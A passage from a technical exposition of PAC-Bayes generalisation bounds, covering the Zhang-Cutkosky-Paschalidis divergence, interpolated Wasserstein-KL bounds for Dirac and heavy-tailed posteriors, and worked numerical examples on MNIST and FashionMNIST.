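Δ(Q) = Δ(P) + E_P[ Δ·(r − 1) ].

Hypotheses to which Q and P give the same density contribute nothing to the last term. Hoeffding-style arguments control Δ(P), and the inequality xt ≤ f(x) + f*(t), with f*(t) proportional to exp(t²/(4n)) and t = nΔ, splits the last term into an exponential moment and a divergence:

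D_ZCP(Q, P; c) = E_P[ |r − 1|·√( ln(1 + c²(r − 1)²) ) ].

The initials stand for Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, who found a similar quantity in 2022 while studying online learning.

To control the exponential moment, the proof imagines a gambler for each hypothesis h. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the examples in turn. The outcome of round i is c_i, the risk of h minus its loss on example i, which lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. The argument has three steps:

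1. A gambler who stakes a constant fraction β of the current wealth multiplies it by 1 + βc_i in each round. Because ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² when |x| ≤ 1/2, the best constant fraction in hindsight yields at least exp(nΔ(h)²/4).
2. A known strategy, which sees only past rounds, always ends with at least 1/√(2(n+1)) of that best wealth.
3. The game is fair, so the strategy's expected wealth stays at 1, also after averaging over h from the prior. By Ville's inequality, this average stays below 1/δ at all sample sizes simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

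Together these steps limit E_P[exp(nΔ²/4)] to √(2(n+1))/δ. The theorem follows: with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every n and every posterior,

Δ(Q) ≤ ( √2·D_ZCP(Q, P; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(ln(2√n/δ)) ) / √n.

Kuzborskij and colleagues prove that D_ZCP is at most of order √(KL·TV) + TV·√(ln c). Because TV never exceeds 1, the bound is never worse than McAllester's up to constant and logarithmic factors, and it can be much better. In one of their examples, with d hypotheses, the KL divergence grows in proportion to d while D_ZCP falls as 1/√d. In another, the posterior draws from the Gaussian prior 99% of the time and otherwise from a Gaussian 100 times wider. The KL divergence is at least 48, but TV is at most 0.01.

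The table applies the theorem to the posterior with 1% of its mass in an improbable region, for n = 10,000 and 95% confidence.

| Prior probability of the region | KL(Q‖P) | McAllester | Kuzborskij and colleagues | McAllester, applied to two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−1,000) | 10 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| e^(−10,000) | 100 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| e^(−100,000) | 1,000 | 0.225 | 0.114 | 0.034 |

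The last column needs no new divergence. One can split Q, as for the TV bound, into the part C that it shares with P and the remainder E, of mass t = TV(Q, P), and apply McAllester's theorem to each. If B denotes McAllester's bound, capped at 1, then

Δ(Q) ≤ (1−t)·B(C) + t·B(E).

Since t·KL(E‖P) is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln 2, the term t·B(E) is also of order √(KL·TV/n), up to logarithms. So the classical theorem already gives the improvement, with smaller constants in this example.

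Neither version helps much with neural networks, because the gain requires a small TV between Q and P, which is rare for Gaussian distributions over many weights. When Q = P, the new bound is 0.050, twice McAllester's.

D_ZCP is still infinite for Dirac posteriors, because its f grows like x√(ln x) and any posterior mass outside the prior's support makes it infinite. It does help when KL is infinite only because of heavy tails. With a Gaussian prior and a Student's t posterior with two degrees of freedom, KL is infinite because the log density ratio grows with the square of the weight and the posterior has infinite variance. D_ZCP is finite in this case because it averages the square root of the log ratio and the posterior has a finite mean. It is infinite for a Cauchy posterior, which has no finite mean.

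Kuzborskij and colleagues also extend their method to the sharper theorem of Langford, Seeger and Maurer. In that bound, a term of order KL·√TV replaces the KL divergence, multiplied asymptotically by (ln n)^1.5, which is about 28 at n = 10,000. They leave open whether better divergences exist.

### Through an intermediate distribution

A Dirac posterior needs a measure of distance between hypotheses. Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Generalisation Bounds via Interpolation*, obtain one by combining KL with an integral probability metric. By the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, the KL divergence is the largest value of E_Q[g] − ln E_P[exp(g)] over all bounded functions g. An (f,Γ)-divergence, which Birrell and colleagues introduced in 2022, restricts g to a chosen class Γ and allows other f-divergences in place of KL. Birrell and colleagues showed that for every intermediate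 distribution R,

D_f^Γ(Q‖P) ≤ W_Γ(Q, R) + D_f(R‖P),

where W_Γ is the integral probability metric for Γ. With Lipschitz functions and KL, the learner covers the distance from P to R at the KL price and the distance from R to Q at the Wasserstein price.

For a loss between 0 and 1, suppose Δ² has Lipschitz constant Λ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q and every R,

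Δ(Q) ≤ √( Λ·W1(Q, R) + (KL(R‖P) + ln(4√n/δ))/(2n) ).

Setting R = Q recovers a KL bound, and setting R = P recovers the Wasserstein bound of Amit and colleagues. The theorem also has a direct proof. McAllester's argument bounds the average of Δ² under every R at once, and moving from R to Q raises that average by at most Λ·W1(Q, R).

### A Dirac posterior and a Gaussian prior

Let the posterior be a single network with weights w, and the prior a Gaussian of width σ_P whose centre is a distance s from w. Take R to be a Gaussian of width σ centred on w. The average distance from w to a draw from R is about σ√d, and the Gaussian formula gives KL(R‖P). Under the square root, the terms that depend on σ are

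Λσ√d + (d/(2n))·[ ln(σ_P/σ) + σ²/(2σ_P²) ].

A wide R is far from w, and a narrow R has a large KL divergence from the prior. When σ is much smaller than σ_P, the minimum is at

σ = √d/(2nΛ).

The table uses d = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, σ_P = 0.1, s = 1 and L = 0.1. The Lipschitz constant of the loss alone implies that Λ is at most 4L = 0.4.

| Width σ of R | Λ·W1(Q, R) | KL(R‖P) | KL(R‖P)/(2n) | Limit on the gap |
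|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 231 | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| 0.00125 | 0.005 | 438 | 0.022 | 0.165 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 691 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | none |

The KL bound alone is infinite here, and the Wasserstein bound from the same theorem, with R = P, is 0.75. The result improves further without the squaring. Adding 2L·W1(Q, R) to McAllester's bound for R gives 0.130 at σ = 0.011.

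With a million examples, the best R is a hundred times narrower and the theorem's bound falls to 0.022. The basic Wasserstein inequality, with a Dirac prior at the same centre, stays above 0.2 at both sample sizes. The interpolated bound shrinks although Λ does not, because the learner can reduce the Wasserstein distance in the bound as n grows.

The bound gains a term of order d·ln(n)/n under the square root. With 10,000 examples, the bound in this example becomes vacuous at about 7,300 weights. This dependence on d is expected from the earlier Dirac argument, and here the KL divergence of R replaces the covering number.

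The last step adds less to the bound when the loss is smoother. The noise in R is symmetric, so the first-order changes cancel on average. If all second derivatives of the loss are at most M, the average gap then changes by at most Mdσ². With M = 0.1, d = 100 and σ = 0.01, this is 0.001, compared with 0.02 from the Lipschitz condition. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) gives a bound of this general form for deterministic predictors and unbounded losses. It contains the KL divergence of a distribution around the predictor and a separate term for the step from that distribution to the predictor.

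### Posteriors without a density

The same method applies to the fractal limits of stochastic gradient descent. In the Cantor example with a standard Gaussian prior, let R be the distribution of the weight after eight training steps. R has a KL divergence of about 3.4 from the prior and lies within a Wasserstein distance of 0.0002 of the limiting fractal posterior. For L = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound for the fractal posterior is 0.026.

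Viallard and colleagues treat a model of SGD with heavy-tailed noise. A parameter α between 1 and 2 sets how heavy the tails are, and α = 2 means Gaussian noise. For α below 2, the long-run distribution of the weights has no known formula, so its KL divergence from a prior is hard to bound. They take R to be the long-run distribution under Gaussian noise, for which KL estimates exist. An earlier result limits the Wasserstein distance between the two to a constant times

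d ln(d)·(2 − α)·ln(1/(2 − α)).

For 100 weights and α = 1.99, this is already 21 times the constant, so Λ has to be very small for the bound to be useful.

### Training with the interpolated bound

Viallard and colleagues minimised the bound over both Q and R, for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer of 600 units. The table gives results for Dirac posteriors, with risk measured by a margin loss. The Wasserstein-only columns use the bound of Amit and colleagues.

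| Model and dataset | Test risk, interpolated | Bound, interpolated | Test risk, Wasserstein only | Bound, Wasserstein only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 0.077 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 1.078 |
| Linear, FashionMNIST | 0.115 | 0.317 | 0.361 | 1.040 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.111 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 2.414 |
| Network, FashionMNIST | 0.162 | 0.683 | 0.884 | 3.537 |

The interpolated bound was below 1 on all five datasets tested, with both kinds of model. However, the MNIST bounds are vacuous for the error rate, since converting from this margin loss again multiplies the bound by 10, which turns 0.294 into 2.94.

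The bounds also rest on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Viallard and colleagues prove that the slope of the gap is at most

2ρ + 3L·√(2 ln(4/δ)/n).

Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and ρ is the largest signed average of loss differences between two hypotheses, divided by the distance between them. For the linear models L is about 35, and with the 60,000 MNIST images the second term is about 1.4, compared with a worst case of 2L = 71. ρ is estimated by gradient ascent over pairs of hypotheses. If the search stops short of the true maximum, the estimate is too small and the certificate is not guaranteed to hold.

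Interpolation did not improve the bound for Gaussian posteriors. On MNIST, the linear model's bound was 0.338 with interpolation and 0.333 with KL alone, and the optimiser made the Wasserstein term almost zero. The reason is that, by the formula for the best width, replacing Q with a wider intermediate distribution R lowers the total only if the width of Q is below about √d/(2nΛ), which is 0.00125 in the worked example.

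### Combining other divergences

The construction also accepts other f-divergences. For a gap Δ in the class Γ, Viallard and colleagues prove

Δ(Q) ≤ 2W_Γ(Q, R) + 2KL(P‖R) + a confidence term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n),

and similar bounds with the squared Hellinger distance and TV. They describe these as the first tractable PAC-Bayes bounds to use the reverse KL divergence or the squared Hellinger distance.

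None of the divergence terms shrinks with n, and none could without further assumptions. The earlier posterior that uses a memorising network with probability t has a gap of about t. Its TV distance from the prior is also about t, as are its reverse KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance when t is small.

If the distance between any two different hypotheses is 1, W1 equals TV, and the slope of the gap depends on the Rademacher complexity ℜ. Setting R = P gives a uniform convergence bound with a leading term of 4ℜ, compared with 2ℜ in the classical bound. For the linear predictors with ℜ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.088 and the classical one is 0.035.
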